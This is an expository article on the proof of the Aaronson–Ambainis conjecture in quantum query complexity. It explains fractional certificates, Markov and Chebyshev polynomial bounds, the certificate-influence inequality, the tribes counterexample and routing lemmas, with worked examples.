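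Blanc and colleagues used query weights instead of influences. The weight of a position in one query is the probability that a measurement just before the query would find the algorithm about to read that position. The weights add up to T over all queries and positions. Blanc and colleagues conjectured that if a quantum algorithm confidently answers yes on a fair share of inputs and confidently answers no on another fair share, some position must have a large average weight. This follows from the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and still implies the simulation conjecture.

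For one round, the new conjecture has a proof of about a page. The algorithm chooses all its queries before it learns anything, so the weights are the same for every input. Suppose that no weight exceeds w, and that the algorithm answers yes with probability at least 2/3 on a set containing a fraction δ of all inputs and at most 1/3 on another set of the same size. By a standard concentration inequality, some input in the first set and some input in the second differ only in positions whose total weight is at most of order √(wT log(1/δ)). This total must be at least a positive constant, because an algorithm can't distinguish two inputs if it puts almost no weight on the positions where they differ. So w is at least of order 1/(T log(1/δ)).

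A classical algorithm can therefore read every position whose weight is above this threshold. Because the weights add up to T, at most on the order of T² log(1/δ) positions are above it. Except on a small fraction of inputs, the remaining bits can't switch the answer between a confident yes and a confident no.

With more rounds, the weights in later rounds depend on earlier answers, so they vary from input to input. Handling this makes the simulation more expensive. For T queries in r rounds, the first version of the paper gives a classical algorithm with

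2^O(r²) · (T·log(1/δ)/ε)^O(r)

queries, which estimates the probability of yes to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For any fixed number of rounds this is polynomial in T. The bound improves on the exponential one as long as r is at most of order √T, and the authors later brought it down to T^O(r) for fixed ε and δ. An exponential speedup on typical inputs would therefore need a number of rounds that grows at least as a fixed power of T.

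PSI's theorem removes the restriction on rounds, but this result still gives a much better bound when the simulation may fail on only a tiny fraction δ of inputs. As PSI points out, the number of classical queries that follows from the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is polynomial in 1/δ. The bound for few rounds depends only on a power of log(1/δ).

Liu and Mutreja independently found a polynomial simulation for one round. Their method also allows the quantum algorithm to make up to about log T/log log T sequential queries before the parallel batch. After the two groups exchanged their results, Liu and Mutreja extended theirs to any fixed number of rounds, with T^O(4^r) classical queries for r rounds of T queries each. The exponent grows much faster with r than in Blanc and colleagues' bound, but both bounds are polynomial when r is fixed. Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos treated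 one-round algorithms that measure all their qubits and answer yes on at most R of the possible outcomes. Their simulation needs on the order of T·R² queries.

Blanc and colleagues disclose that they used ChatGPT 5.4 to search the literature, type up handwritten notes, check proofs and copy-edit the paper.

### The last months before the proof

Work on the polynomial side continued through September 2026. Ivanisvili, who had found the flaw in the 2019 proof, proved the conjecture for polynomials whose coefficients have the same absolute value within each degree, again with bits written as −1 and 1. One example is majority on five bits, whose coefficients have size 3/8 for single variables, 1/8 for products of three variables and 3/8 for the product of all five. Montanaro's theorem doesn't apply to it, because the sizes differ and the terms have different degrees.

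According to PSI, Ivanisvili's proof uses Bohnenblust–Hille-type inequalities, which bound a sum of powers of the coefficients of a bounded polynomial. The constants in his versions grow only polynomially with the degree, so they avoid the exponential loss of the hypercontractive inequality. Blanc and colleagues also credit Slote, Tseng and Volberg with a proof for polynomials whose nonzero coefficients all have the same absolute value. Neither result gives much information about polynomials whose coefficients differ greatly in size.

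In the same month, *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) showed that versions of the conjecture for several other input distributions are equivalent to the original.

OpenAI released AI solutions to many open problems in October. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was not among them, which surprised Aaronson, who assumed the company had tried it.

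## What is a fractional certificate, and why do low-degree polynomials have cheap ones?

A fractional certificate for a function at a given input assigns each variable a non-negative weight, such that flipping any set of bits in that input changes the function's value by at most the set's total weight. Its cost is the sum of all the weights. Agarwal and Ben-David (2024) proved in *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy* that every bounded polynomial of degree d has a fractional certificate of cost at most (π²/4)·d², or about 2.5·d², at every input. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture builds on a bound of this kind.

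### The proof in four steps

1. A bounded polynomial of degree d has a fractional certificate of cost O(d²) at every input.
2. A yes-or-no function with cheap fractional certificates has an influential variable. The certificate-influence inequality makes this precise.
3. The certificate-influence inequality depends on a lemma that matches the yes-inputs of a function with each other. The proof of this lemma studies the determinant of a large matrix.
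4. To return to polynomials, choose a threshold t and ask whether p(x) is greater than t. This question is a yes-or-no function, and its certificates come from those of p. Combining the results for many thresholds gives an influential variable of p itself.

PSI's paper divides the same proof into six links. It calls a fractional certificate a "row", because the certificates for all 2ⁿ inputs form the rows of a matrix with one column for each variable.

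This proof uses certificates where the OSSS inequality for yes-or-no functions uses classical queries. A function can have low-cost certificates even if computing it takes many queries. For example, computing the average of n bits exactly takes n queries, but the average has a fractional certificate of cost 1 at every input.

### Ordinary certificates

An ordinary certificate for a yes-or-no function at an input x is a set of positions whose bits in x settle the answer, so every input that agrees with x at those positions has the same answer. For Majority on three bits at the input 110, the first two positions form a certificate, because two 1s make a majority whatever the third bit is. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), Noam Nisan defined this notion in 1989.

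The bits that an error-free classical algorithm reads on x form a certificate for x, so the smallest certificate for x is no larger than the number of queries the algorithm makes on x.

Equivalently, a set of positions is a certificate at x exactly when it shares at least one position with every set of bits whose flipping changes the answer at x. If it missed one of these sets, we could flip that set and change the answer without changing any bit in the certificate.

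### Weights instead of sets

A fractional certificate for a yes-or-no function gives each variable i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 such that every set of bits whose flipping changes the answer has total weight at least 1. An ordinary certificate is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and its size is the number of positions with weight 1.

The AND of two bits, which is 1 only at the input 11, is the simplest example.

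| Input | Sets of bits whose flipping changes the answer | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | {1}, {2} and {1, 2} | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 01 | {1} | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 10 | {2} | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 00 | {1, 2} | ½ and ½ | 1 |

No valid weights have a smaller total for any of the four inputs. At 00, the weights 1 and 0 also add up to 1, so splitting the weight doesn't lower the total.

Majority on n bits, with n odd, shows how much smaller a fractional certificate can be than an ordinary one. At the all-ones input, an ordinary certificate needs (n + 1)/2 positions. But the answer changes only if at least (n + 1)/2 bits flip, so a fractional certificate can put a weight of 2/n on every bit, and its total weight is 2 for every n. The same weights work at the all-zeros input.

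Fractional certificates for Majority need more total weight when the vote is close. Suppose there are 101 bits, of which m are 1s, with m at least 51. Changing the answer requires flipping at least m − 50 of the 1s, so the smallest fractional certificate puts weight 1/(m − 50) on each 1, for a total of m/(m − 50). This total is just under 2 for m = 101 and about 9.3 for m = 56. For m = 51 it is 51, the same as for an ordinary certificate, because flipping any single 1 changes the answer.

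### Random checks

Fractional certificates are closely related to checking an input by reading random bits. Suppose a memory should contain 101 bits, all equal to 1. If it contains more 0s than 1s, reading one bit at random reveals the error more than half the time.

Aaronson studied such checks in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*. His randomised verifier for an input x always accepts x and rejects each input that has a different answer with probability at least 1/2. In his thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, he showed that a simple verifier is optimal up to a constant factor. It reads each bit i independently with some probability λᵢ and rejects if any bit it reads differs from x. On average, it reads λ₁ + … + λₙ bits.

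These probabilities are almost a fractional certificate. Let y be an input with a different answer from x. If the positions where y differs from x have total weight at least 1, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so it rejects y often enough. Conversely, a verifier that rejects y with probability at least 1/2 must give those positions a total weight of at least 1/2. Doubling its probabilities therefore gives a fractional certificate.

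### Polynomials with values between 0 and 1

For a bounded polynomial p, the weights at x must satisfy

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ the sum of λᵢ over all positions i where x and y differ,

for every input y. If p takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the same as the definition for yes-or-no functions.

PSI's four-bit example, 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, contains the AND of x₁ and x₂, so the weights those two bits need depend on the input. At 1111, flipping either x₁ or x₂ lowers the value by 0.2, so each needs weight 0.2. With 0.1 for x₃ and 0.5 for x₄, the total weight is 1. At 0000, flipping x₁ and x₂ together raises the value by 0.2, but flipping just one of them has no effect, so a weight of 0.1 on each is enough. The weights for x₃ and x₄ stay the same, and the total is 0.8.

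For the average of n bits, a weight of 1/n on every variable is a fractional certificate at every input. More generally, a polynomial c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ has a fractional certificate with weights |c₁|, …, |cₙ|, which add up to at most 1 if the polynomial is bounded. At higher degrees the total can exceed 1, but fractional certificates with small total weight still exist.

Every function has a fractional certificate at every input, since we can give each variable a weight equal to the largest possible change in the function's value. For a bounded function, these weights can add up to as much as n. When the degree is low, the theorem of Agarwal and Ben-David gives a certificate whose total weight has a bound that does not depend on n.

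### Flipping single bits

The proof of the theorem starts by flipping single bits. Each weight λᵢ must be at least |p(x) − p(xⁱ)|, the change in p when bit i flips, so a certificate's total weight can be small only if the sum of these changes is small.

Markov's inequality for polynomials shows that they do. It states that if a polynomial of degree d in one variable t stays between 0 and 1 for all t from 0 to 1, its slope on that interval is never steeper than d². For example, 4t(1 − t) has degree 2 and slope 4 at t = 0.

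To apply this to p, fix an input x and let R be the set of bits whose individual flips lower p. Flip each bit in R independently with probability t, and let q(t) be the average value of p afterwards. Then q has three useful properties:

- It is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, because each term of p multiplies at most d bits and the average of each flipped bit is either t or 1 − t.
- It stays between 0 and 1, because it is an average of values of p.
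- Its slope at t = 0 is the sum of the changes p(xⁱ) − p(x) over all i in R. When t is tiny, two flips at once are so rare that they don't affect the slope.

By Markov's inequality, the drops in p add up to at most d². The same argument bounds the rises, so all the changes add up to at most 2d². *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2014) removed the factor of 2 with Sarantopoulos's version of Markov's inequality for polynomials in many variables.

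### Flipping overlapping sets of bits

A certificate also has to cover sets of bits that flip together. If the sets are disjoint, we can give each set a switch that flips all its bits. As a function of the switches, p is still bounded and still has degree at most d, so the changes for disjoint sets also add up to at most d².

A fractional certificate can need more total weight than the maximum number of disjoint sets of bits that each change the answer when flipped. For Majority on three bits at 111, such a set must contain at least two bits, so any two of them overlap and the maximum is 1. The smallest fractional certificate puts weight 1/2 on each bit, for a total of 3/2.

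Fractional packings close this gap. A fractional packing gives each set S of bits a weight κ_S ≥ 0, and for every bit, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to at most 1. In the Majority example, we can give weight 1/2 to each of the three pairs of bits. Each bit is in two pairs, so this is a valid packing. Flipping any pair changes the answer by 1, so the weighted sum of the changes is 3/2, which equals the certificate's total weight.

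We next show that for every fractional packing, the weighted sum of the changes in p is at most (π²/4)·d². In PSI's version of the argument, we choose a large number N and make a list in which each set S appears about κ_S·N times, so each bit belongs to at most N sets on the list. Each entry on the list has its own switch. If c of the switches for sets containing bit i are on, we flip bit i with probability r(c), where r is a polynomial to be chosen later. Let G be the average value of p after these random flips, as a function of the switches.

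We need r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Then no bits flip when all the switches are off, and turning on a single switch flips exactly the bits in its set. For c from 2 to N, several switches are on and we only need G to stay bounded, so r(c) can be any number between 0 and 1.

The degree of G is at most d times the degree of r, so r should have as low a degree as possible. Setting r(c) = 1 for every c from 1 to N would require degree N, which is too high. Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate between −1 and 1 and are as steep at the ends of that interval as Markov's inequality allows, give a suitable r with degree only about (π/2)·√N. For N = 4, the construction gives

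r(c) = c(3 − c)²/4,

which has degree 3 and takes the values 0, 1, ½, 0 and 1 at c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For N = 100, degree 16 is enough.

The bound for single bits applies to the switches of G. If we start with all the switches off and turn on each one alone, the resulting changes in G add up to at most the square of G's degree, which is about (π²/4)·d²·N. Each set S appears κ_S·N times on the list, so dividing by N gives the bound for the packing. The rounding errors disappear as N grows.

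### From packings to certificates

Finding the smallest certificate at an input x is a linear programming problem, which means minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Every such problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual here is to find the fractional packing with the largest weighted sum of changes.

One half of this relationship is easy to check. For any certificate and any packing,

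Σ κ_S·|p(x) − p(x^S)| ≤ Σ κ_S·(total weight of S in the certificate) ≤ λ₁ + … + λₙ,

where both sums run over all sets S, and x^S is x with the bits in S flipped. The last inequality holds because the packing counts each λᵢ with total weight at most 1. No packing can therefore exceed the cost of a certificate. The duality theorem adds that the best packing and the cheapest certificate have equal values, as in the Majority example, where both are 3/2.

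Since no packing exceeds (π²/4)·d², some certificate has total weight at most (π²/4)·d². The argument doesn't determine the individual weights, and the rest of the proof doesn't depend on their values.

### Where the proof uses the degree

Blanc and colleagues point out that only this step uses the polynomial's low degree. The rest of the proof works for any bounded function with cheap fractional certificates, even if its degree is high. One such function is |2s − 1|, where s is the average of n bits. Flipping k bits changes it by at most 2k/n, so it has a certificate of cost 2 at every input. Its degree is more than n/2. Its values fall along one line while s is below 1/2 and rise along another afterwards, and a polynomial of degree n/2 or less that matched the first line up to there would have to stay on it for all s.

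The shorter proof by Huffstutler and colleagues uses the degree differently. It starts with a yes-or-no question with a promise, and assigns weights only to inputs that satisfy the promise. For any yes-input x and no-input y, it takes the smaller of the two weights at each position where x and y differ, and requires these smaller weights to add up to at least 1. This is stricter than the condition for fractional certificates. The classical adversary measure is the smallest possible value, under this condition, of the largest total weight on any input. If a quantum algorithm answers the question with T queries, this measure is at most of order T².

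### How the bound developed

Avishay Tal introduced fractional certificates for yes-or-no functions, as did Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan independently in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). Raghav Kulkarni and Tal then showed that for a yes-or-no function of degree d, every input has a fractional certificate of total weight at most d².

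In *On Query-to-Communication Lifting for Adversary Bounds* (2020), Anshu, Ben-David and Kundu proved a bound of order d² even for yes-or-no functions that a polynomial of degree d only approximates. They replaced each input bit with the OR of many new bits to turn overlapping sets into disjoint ones.

Lovett and Zhang (2023), in *Fractional Certificates for Bounded Functions*, obtained the first bound for bounded polynomials in general. They used a weaker kind of certificate, which only has to cover sets of bits whose flipping changes p by at least ε. Its cost is at most of order

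d⁸ · (log n)¹⁶ / ε⁴,

which still depends on n, though only through its logarithm. Their plan for deriving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture from this bound needed a further inequality, which later turned out to be false as stated.

Agarwal and Ben-David gave a bound of (π²/4)·d² the following year. Dividing it by ε gives a bound for Lovett and Zhang's kind of certificate. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million variables, the new bound is about 2,500, while the earlier formula exceeds 10³⁰ even without its constant factor.

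The first step of the conjecture's proof was available two years before the rest because Agarwal and Ben-David needed the bound for a different problem. They wanted to show that a quantum version of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly powerful complexity classes, has infinitely many distinct levels relative to a random oracle. To do this, they proved that low-degree polynomials become much simpler when most of their input bits are fixed, and they used certificates to identify which of the remaining bits could still matter.

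PSI's paper includes its own proof of the bound so that readers don't have to look elsewhere. This proof uses only the classical form of Markov's inequality, so its constant is π²/2, twice as large.

### The best constant

No general bound on a certificate's total weight can grow more slowly than d². Filmus and colleagues used Chebyshev polynomials of s, the average of the input bits, to show that their bound on single-bit changes is sharp, and the same functions need certificates with large total weight. For degree 2, the function is 4s(1 − s). Flipping one bit of the all-zeros input raises it from 0 to (4/n)(1 − 1/n), so each of the n weights must be at least that large. Their total is therefore at least 4(1 − 1/n), which approaches d² = 4 as n grows. The lower bounds for the corresponding functions of higher degree also approach d².

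The best constant in front of d² is therefore between 1 and π²/4 (about 2.47), but its exact value is an open question. For polynomials with values between −1 and 1, as in PSI's paper, both bounds are twice as large. Lowering the constant from π²/4 to 1 would raise the influence that the proof guarantees by a factor of about 6, without changing the powers of variance and degree.

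## Why must a yes-or-no function with cheap certificates have an influential variable?

A fractional certificate for a yes-input and one for a no-input must both put weight on some of the positions where the two inputs differ. If the certificates have little total weight, some variables must appear in many of them. The certificate-influence inequality implies that at least one variable is then influential. The proof compares the certificates of every yes-input with those of every no-input.

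### The inequality

Let f be a yes-or-no function that takes both values. Choose a fractional certificate for f at every input, and write c(x) for the cost of the one at x. Define two averages over all 2ⁿ inputs:

- A is the average of 1/c(x), with every no-input counting as 0.
- B is the average of 1/c(x), with every yes-input counting as 0.

The certificate-influence inequality is

largest influence ≥ 4·A·B.

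For the AND of two bits, the only yes-input is 11. Its certificate has cost 2, so A = 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. The three no-inputs have certificates of cost 1, so B = 3/4. The guaranteed influence is 4 · 1/8 · 3/4 = 3/8. Each bit decides the answer whenever the other is 1, so each has a true influence of 1/2.

The function f = x₁ meets the bound exactly, so the factor 4 is the best possible. A weight of 1 on x₁ is a certificate at every input, so A and B are both 1/2. Then 4AB = 1, which is the influence of x₁.

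The majority function shows how far the inequality's bound can fall below the true influence. On a typical input the vote is close, and the cheapest certificate has cost about √n. For large n, the bound 4AB is about 2/(πn), which is the square of each variable's true influence. With a million and one bits, the bound is about 6 · 10⁻⁷ and each influence is about 8 · 10⁻⁴. This gap is acceptable here because the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture requires only some fixed power.

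### Lovett and Zhang's plan

Lovett and Zhang had looked for an inequality of this kind in 2023, but they stated it in terms of distance. Let Y be a set of inputs and x an input outside it. Suppose that we pick a member of Y at random, using whatever probabilities we like, and try to keep the chance of a difference from x low at every single position. The distance from x to Y is the smallest p for which we can keep all these chances at or below p. (In geometric language, this is the L∞ distance from x to the convex hull of Y.)

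Two examples led them to their conjecture. First, let X contain the inputs with x₁ = 0 and Y those with x₁ = 1. The variable x₁ has a large influence, and every input in X has distance 1 from Y because position 1 always differs. Now let X contain the inputs with at most n/2 − √n ones and Y those with at least n/2 + √n, so that no variable has a large influence. From an input on the edge of X, we can reach Y by flipping about 2√n of its 0s at random, so each position differs with a chance of order only 1/√n.

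Lovett and Zhang conjectured that this holds in general. They defined the influence of a variable on a set as the probability that flipping the variable moves a random member of the set out of the set. They conjectured that if no variable has influence above τ on X or on Y, then some input in X is at distance at most a fixed power of τ from Y. They modeled the conjecture on an inequality of Michel Talagrand, which uses Euclidean distance and needs no condition on the influences.

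The conjecture would have been enough because cheap certificates keep sets far apart. Let p be a bounded polynomial of low degree with average t. For some small α, let X be the set of inputs where p is at most t − α, and let Y be the set where p is at least t + α. If p has substantial variance, neither set is tiny.

Let x in X have a fractional certificate of total weight K. Going from x to any y in Y changes p by at least 2α, so the positions where they differ have total weight at least 2α. When y is random, the average weight of these positions is therefore also at least 2α. This average is the sum of each position's weight times its chance of differing. Since the weights add up to K, some position differs with probability at least 2α/K. Every input in X therefore has distance at least 2α/K from Y.

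By the conjecture, some variable then has influence at least a fixed power of 2α/K on X or Y. Suppose it has this influence on X. Flipping this variable often moves p from below t − α to above it. Lovett and Zhang showed that, for a suitable α, most of these moves are large enough to make the variable influential for p as well.

### The tribes function

The conjectured inequality is false. Both PSI and Blanc and colleagues describe the counterexample, the tribes function of Ben-Or and Linial. It divides the bits into 2^w tribes of w bits each and outputs yes if at least one tribe is all 1s.

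With w = 10, there are 1,024 tribes and 10,240 bits. A given tribe is all 1s with probability 1/1,024, so about 63% of inputs are yes-inputs and 37% are no-inputs. Each yes-input has a 10-bit certificate, the bits of one tribe that is all 1s. By the argument above, every yes-input is therefore at distance at least 1/10 from the no-inputs.

Yet every variable has very little influence. Flipping a bit changes the answer only if the other nine bits in its tribe are 1 and no other tribe is all 1s, which happens with probability about 0.0007. For general w, the distance is 1/w, while each influence is at most 2^(1−w), which falls exponentially as w grows. So no fixed power of the influences can bound the distance.

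The no-inputs explain why the certificate-influence inequality survives this example. At a no-input, every tribe contains at least one 0, and flipping all the 0s in any one tribe changes the answer. This gives 1,024 disjoint sets of bits, each of which needs total weight at least 1, so every certificate costs at least 1,024. The inequality therefore guarantees an influence of only

4 · (0.63/10) · (0.37/1,024) ≈ 0.00009.

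Lovett and Zhang's inequality depends only on how far the yes-inputs are from the no-inputs, so it depends only on the yes-inputs' certificates. If we ignored the certificate sizes of the no-inputs and replaced B with the no-inputs' share of all inputs, 0.37, the formula would give 0.09, more than a hundred times the true influence.

As PSI points out, the counterexample refutes the inequality for arbitrary sets, but the plan used the inequality only for sets defined by low-degree polynomials. The tribes function has degree n, so it is not a low-degree polynomial.

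### Averages instead of maximums

Blanc and colleagues note that the OSSS inequality already gives a version that counts the certificates of both yes-inputs and no-inputs, but with the largest cost in place of the averages. It guarantees a variable with influence at least 4·Var[f]/D, where D, the number of classical queries needed to compute f, is at most a fixed power of the largest certificate cost. For ordinary certificates of size at most a at yes-inputs and at most b at no-inputs, D is at most ab, so some variable has influence at least 4·Var[f]/(ab).

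A single expensive input can ruin a bound of this type. PSI gives the example

f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND … AND xₙ).

At the yes-input 011…1, flipping any one of the last n − 1 bits changes the answer, so a certificate must include all of those bits. Any bound that uses the largest certificate size therefore tends to 0 as n grows. But every other input has a certificate of size at most 2, and 4AB is at least 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ, while the true influence of x₁ is almost 1.

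Polynomials often produce high-cost inputs like this. The last step of the proof concerns whether a polynomial p is above a threshold t. If p has a certificate of cost K at x, dividing its weights by |p(x) − t| gives a certificate for this question, because the answer can't change unless p moves by at least that amount. The new cost is K/|p(x) − t|, which has no upper limit when p(x) can be arbitrarily close to t.

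The averages A and B handle these inputs well because each input contributes the reciprocal of its cost, |p(x) − t|/K, which is very small near the threshold. Blanc and colleagues note that a bound using the median cost of yes-inputs and of no-inputs would also be enough for the conjecture, but they know of no substantially simpler proof of it.

The OSSS inequality also has a form that uses the average number of queries, and in PSI's example it does about as well as the new inequality. But applying it to the threshold question would require a classical algorithm that answers the question with few queries on average, and finding one is the purpose of the conjecture.

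### Comparing two certificates

Write λᵢ for the weights of the certificate at a yes-input x and μᵢ for those at a no-input y. The overlap of the two certificates is

overlap(x, y) = the sum of λᵢμᵢ over all positions i where x and y differ.

For ordinary certificates, the overlap is the number of positions in both certificates at which x and y differ. There must be at least one such position. Otherwise, some input would agree with x on all of x's certificate and with y on all of y's certificate, and f would have to equal both yes and no on that input.

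Fractional certificates can have a much smaller overlap. For Majority on n bits, putting weight 2/n on every bit gives a fractional certificate at both the all-ones and all-zeros inputs. These two certificates have an overlap of n · (2/n)² = 4/n, or about 0.04 for 101 bits.

The overlap is never 0, though, because the sum of min(λᵢ, μᵢ) over the positions where x and y differ is at least 1. To prove this, let S be the set of those positions where λᵢ ≤ μᵢ, and flip them in x to get an input z. If the answer at z is no, flipping S changes the answer at x, so the λ-weights on S add up to at least 1. If the answer at z is yes, flipping the remaining differing positions changes the answer at y, so their μ-weights add up to at least 1.

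The all-pairs inequality bounds the total influence from below in terms of the overlaps:

total influence ≥ 4 · the average of 1/overlap(x, y).

The average is over independent random inputs x and y, and a pair counts as 0 unless x is a yes-input and y is a no-input.

Replacing every overlap by 1 turns the all-pairs inequality into the Poincaré inequality. The average becomes the probability that x is a yes-input and y a no-input, which equals Var[f], so the bound becomes 4·Var[f]. With ordinary certificates, the overlaps are at least 1, so the all-pairs inequality follows directly from the Poincaré inequality. It is harder to prove when the overlaps are small, because it then gives a larger lower bound on the total influence than the Poincaré inequality does.

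In general, neither the all-pairs inequality nor the Poincaré inequality implies the other. Three-bit Majority has 16 pairs of a yes-input and a no-input. With the smallest certificates, the overlap is 3/4 for 111 and 000, 2 for each of the three pairs like 110 and 001, and 1 for the other twelve. The all-pairs inequality then gives a lower bound of 0.93 on the total influence, and the Poincaré inequality gives 1. The true value is 1.5.

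### The routing lemma

We can also read the Poincaré inequality as an upper bound on the probability that x is a yes-input and y is a no-input. This probability is at most a quarter of the total influence. The routing lemma strengthens the bound by accounting for how many bits of y we must flip to reach a yes-input.

It also allows us to forbid some of the flips. A monochromatic face of a yes-input x is a set of variables that we can flip at x in any combination without changing the answer. For every yes-input x and no-input y, choose a monochromatic face T of x that contains only positions where x and y differ. The lemma states that we can then assign a yes-input z to each pair in such a way that:

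1. z agrees with y on T, and also at every position where x and y agree.
2. For every variable i, the probability that x is a yes-input, y is a no-input and z differs from y at position i is at most Infᵢ[f]/4.

The first condition lets the route from y to z flip only positions where x and y differ, and none in T. Setting z to x with the bits in T flipped would satisfy this condition, but z would still differ from y at every position outside T where x does. The second condition limits how often the routes use each position.

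Adding up the second condition over all variables shows that the number of flips from y to z, averaged over random x and y, is at most a quarter of the total influence. Pairs where x and y give the same answer again count as 0. Every other pair needs at least one flip, so this bound implies the Poincaré inequality.

### Freezing the heavy positions

To get the all-pairs inequality, we have to choose the sets T so that every route from y to z takes at least 1/overlap(x, y) flips. A short route must flip positions where the certificate at y has a lot of weight. We can rule out short routes by putting those positions into T, which freezes them at their values in y.

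Let τ be the overlap of x and y, and let T contain the positions where x and y differ and μᵢ is greater than τ. The routing lemma applies only if T is a monochromatic face of x. For every i in T, the ratio μᵢ/τ is more than 1. If the λ-weights on T are not all 0, their sum is therefore less than

the sum of λᵢμᵢ/τ over T ≤ overlap(x, y)/τ = 1.

The positions in T have total weight less than 1 at x, so flipping any of them can't change the answer. T is therefore a monochromatic face, as required.

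Let z be the yes-input that the lemma provides. Since y is a no-input, the positions where y and z differ have total μ-weight at least 1. None of them is in T, so each has weight at most τ, and there are at least 1/τ of them. Every route therefore has at least 1/overlap(x, y) flips. The routing lemma limits the average number of flips to a quarter of the total influence, which gives the all-pairs inequality.

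Freezing can greatly change the length of a route. Suppose that f takes 102 bits and outputs yes if the first bit is 1 or if most of the other 101 bits are 1. Let x be the all-ones input and y the all-zeros input. Flipping only the first bit of y gives a yes-input.

At x, changing the answer requires flipping the first bit and at least 51 others, so weights of 1/2 on the first bit and 1/102 on each of the others form a certificate. At y, weights of 1 on the first bit and 1/51 on each of the others form a certificate. The overlap is about 0.52, and only the first bit's weight at y exceeds it. With that bit frozen, changing the answer at y requires at least 51 flips, although the argument guarantees only 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

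### From the total influence to the largest

The all-pairs inequality bounds the sum of the influences, but the conjecture is about the largest one. Dividing the sum by the number of variables, n, would give a bound on the largest influence that depends on n. Instead, we give each variable i a length ℓᵢ > 0 and choose short lengths for the variables that matter little to the certificates.

The previous argument still works if we measure each route by the total length of the positions it flips. The overlap becomes

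s(x, y) = the sum of λᵢμᵢ/ℓᵢ over all positions i where x and y differ,

and we freeze a position if μᵢ/ℓᵢ is greater than s(x, y). The result is

ℓ₁·Inf₁[f] + … + ℓₙ·Infₙ[f] ≥ 4 · the average of 1/s(x, y).

If M is the largest influence, the left side is at most M times the sum of the lengths.

Blanc and colleagues choose the lengths from the certificates of the yes-inputs. In the notation used here, ℓᵢ is the average of λᵢ/c(x)² over all inputs x, with no-inputs counting as 0. The weights λᵢ at x add up to c(x), so the lengths add up to A, the average of 1/c(x) over all inputs, again with no-inputs counting as 0. (A variable with no weight at any yes-input gets an arbitrarily small positive length.) By the inequality, the average of 1/s(x, y) is then at most MA/4.

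The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of an average of products by the product of the averages of the squares, completes the argument. Because x and y are independent, AB is the average of 1/(c(x)·c(y)) over all pairs, where only pairs of a yes-input and a no-input count. Multiplying and dividing by the square root of s(x, y) gives

(AB)² ≤ [average of s(x, y)/(c(x)²·c(y)²)] · [average of 1/s(x, y)].

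The average in the second bracket is at most MA/4. To bound the average in the first bracket, we extend the sum in s(x, y) to all positions, which can only make it larger. Position i then contributes the product of 1/ℓᵢ, the average of λᵢ/c(x)² and the average of μᵢ/c(y)². The first two factors cancel by the choice of ℓᵢ. Summing the third over all positions gives the average of 1/c(y) over the no-inputs, which is B. So (AB)² ≤ B · MA/4, and dividing by AB and multiplying by 4 gives 4AB ≤ M.

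Huffstutler and colleagues avoid the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality by proving a special case. Suppose that a fraction δ₁ of all inputs are yes-inputs with certificates of cost at most γ₁, and a fraction δ₀ are no-inputs with certificates of cost at most γ₀. They show that some variable has influence at least

δ₀δ₁/(γ₀γ₁).

Other inputs may have certificates of any cost. This suits their proof, which controls the certificates only on inputs that satisfy a promise.

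The proof sets each length ℓᵢ to 2γ₀ times the average of λᵢ over the cheap yes-inputs, so the lengths add up to at most 2γ₀γ₁. For each cheap no-input y, it freezes the positions where μᵢ > ℓᵢ. The μ-weights of these positions add up to at most γ₀, so their smaller lengths do too. By the definition of ℓᵢ, their λ-weights then add up to at most 1/2 on average over the cheap yes-inputs.

So for at least half of the cheap yes-inputs, the frozen positions have total λ-weight less than 1 and form a monochromatic face. Every route for these pairs has length at least 1, because it flips positions with total μ-weight at least 1 and each position's length is at least its μ-weight. These pairs make up at least δ₀δ₁/2 of all pairs. By the routing lemma, their fraction is at most a quarter of M · 2γ₀γ₁, which gives the bound.

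Huffstutler and colleagues had spent four months on their approach before PSI's announcement. They write that their missing ingredient was something that could serve the same purpose as this inequality.

### From opposite corners to all pairs

The routing lemma covers every pair of a yes-input and a no-input, but we only need a similar result for opposite corners of the cube, x and x̄, where x̄ is x with all its bits flipped. Suppose we choose a monochromatic face T for each yes-input x. By the antipodal routing lemma, we can then match each yes-input x with a yes-input z that agrees with x̄ on T, such that for every variable i, the probability that a random x is a yes-input and z differs from x̄ at position i is at most Infᵢ[f]/2. The proof of this lemma uses determinants.

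To apply this to an arbitrary pair x and y, fix the bits where they agree and let the others vary. The resulting inputs form a smaller cube, or subcube, in which x and y are opposite corners. No other subcube has them as opposite corners. For three bits, for example, there are 27 subcubes: 8 single corners, 12 edges, 6 square faces and the whole cube. They contain 8, 24, 24 and 8 ordered pairs of opposite corners, which together make up all 64 ordered pairs of inputs. (A single corner counts as opposite to itself.)

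We apply the antipodal routing lemma separately in every subcube. If x is a yes-input and the opposite corner y is a no-input, we use the face T chosen for that pair. If both are yes-inputs, we take T to be the empty set. The input z that the lemma provides lies in the subcube, so it matches x and y wherever they agree with each other, and it matches y on T. This is the first condition of the routing lemma.

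For the second condition, choosing x and y independently at random is the same as choosing x at random and then flipping the bit at each position i independently with probability 1/2 to get y.

- With probability 1/2, bit i does not flip. Then x, y and z all have the same bit there, so z can't differ from y.
- With probability 1/2, bit i flips, so it is free to vary in the subcube. Within that subcube, the antipodal routing lemma limits the probability of a difference to half the influence of i.

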